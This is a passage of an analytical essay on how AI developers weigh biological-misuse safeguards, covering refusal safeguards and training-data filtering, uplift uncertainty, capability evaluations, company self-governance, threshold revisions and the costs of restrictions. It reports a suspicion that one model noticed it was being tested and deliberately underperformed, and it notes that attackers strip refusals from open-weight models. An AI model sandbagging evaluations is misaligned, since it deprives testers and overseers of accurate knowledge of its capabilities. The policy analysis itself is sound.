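Safeguards alone are best for the hosted model, because adding the filter would prevent another $20 million of harm but cost users $50 million. On the open-weight model, attackers remove the refusals, while ordinary users who leave them in are still inconvenienced by them. Safeguards are therefore slightly worse than doing nothing, and filtering is best.

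If someone undoes the filter and shares the result, filtering totals $350 million, which is worse than not filtering at all. Filtering is still the better bet as long as the developer thinks the chance of this is below 75%, because

*150 + 200 × 0.75 = 300.*

The developer also has to decide whether to release the weights. The best hosted option totals $50 million and the best open one $150 million, so release is worthwhile if openness brings more than $100 million a year in other benefits, such as cheaper research. If the developer is sure that someone will undo the filter, it shouldn't filter, and those benefits would have to exceed $250 million a year.

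The uplift can change every one of these choices. Here are the totals for other values, in millions of dollars a year, with everything else the same:

| Uplift (percentage points) | Neither | Safeguards that hold | Filtering that holds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 21 | 53 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 25 | 67 | 72 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 50 | 150 | 80 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 383 | 103 |

For a hosted model, doing nothing is best if the uplift is below about 0.02 percentage points, safeguards alone are best between 0.02 and 0.75, and combining safeguards with filtering is best above 0.75. Filtering alone is never the best option, because here it costs more than safeguards and prevents less harm. For an open-weight model whose refusals get removed, the remaining options are filtering and doing nothing, and filtering is better once the uplift exceeds 0.075 points.

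The harm per success matters just as much. OpenAI's framework focuses on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At $200 billion per success, the original uplift of 0.3 points would add $6 billion a year of expected harm. On a hosted model, the total would be $620 million with safeguards alone and $270 million with both measures. A developer who worries mainly about the largest catastrophes can therefore reasonably filter a hosted model as well, even if filtering would waste money against smaller attacks.

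### How uncertain uplift affects the choice

The uplift is far too uncertain to use such a table with confidence. In a laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that people were 1.32 times as likely to succeed with models as without them, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to a starting chance of 0.1%, the central estimate gives an uplift of 0.032 percentage points, which would favour leaving the open-weight model unfiltered. The top of the interval gives 0.135 points, which would favour filtering it. At the bottom, the model would reduce the attacker's chance of success. The real uncertainty is larger, because the trial didn't measure attacks.

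The companies' own tests have a similar problem. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz describes an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 to work on two difficult scientific problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for results produced with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

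Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that such decisions come down to "vibes" and asks what higher number would have changed the answer. His question is fair, because the threshold's wording includes no rule for combining results that point in different directions. Saving three weeks of work sounds close to replacing a scarce specialist, while a feasibility score of 3 sounds far from it.

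Outside testers don't always settle how capable a model is either. OpenAI's own biology tests found little change from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz reports that Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. He suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and did worse than it could. Under OpenAI's framework, when a model may be hiding its ability, testers should find a way around the problem or assume a cautious upper bound. That assumption can still be wrong, and a very cautious one would put many ordinary models over the threshold.

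### Developers as their own judges

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. All of them work for or help run an organisation that loses money when a release is late. But they also know the model and its safeguards better than anyone outside, so handing the decision to outsiders might make it less well informed.

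The arrangement may be fragile. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in May 2026, two weeks before it released Mythos 5. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires a model that can stand in for a world-leading specialist from the design of a weapon to its use. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording is more specific and so easier to test, but it seems to describe a more capable model.

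The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it can't promise to follow those recommendations alone, because if a careful developer stops, less careful ones will set the pace. That could well be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and then none would have to stop.

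Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are good enough, and it aims to have outside experts review its risk reports. METR and the UK AI Security Institute were among the groups that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Outside testing is a real check on claims about capability, but less of one on the decision to release, which the company still makes.

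### What restrictions cost

The thresholds in the table at the start are based only on harm. Once a model crosses one, the developer has to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, however much less useful that makes the model to people who would have used it well. Anthropic's policy goes somewhat further, saying that its risk reports will explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

Developers publish some information about the downsides of their safeguards. Anthropic has reported the share of sessions in which a safeguard triggers, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Neither figure measures what users lose when a request is blocked. The request might have been a student's idle question or a step a hospital needed to repair its network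 before an attack.

A developer could learn more by giving the less restricted model to a random sample of the vetted biologists and security engineers who apply, then comparing what they achieve over six months with what the other applicants achieve. The $20 million in the worked example would then at least be an estimate. Developers that filter training data could run the same comparison between models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, although training a second large model just for this purpose would be very expensive.
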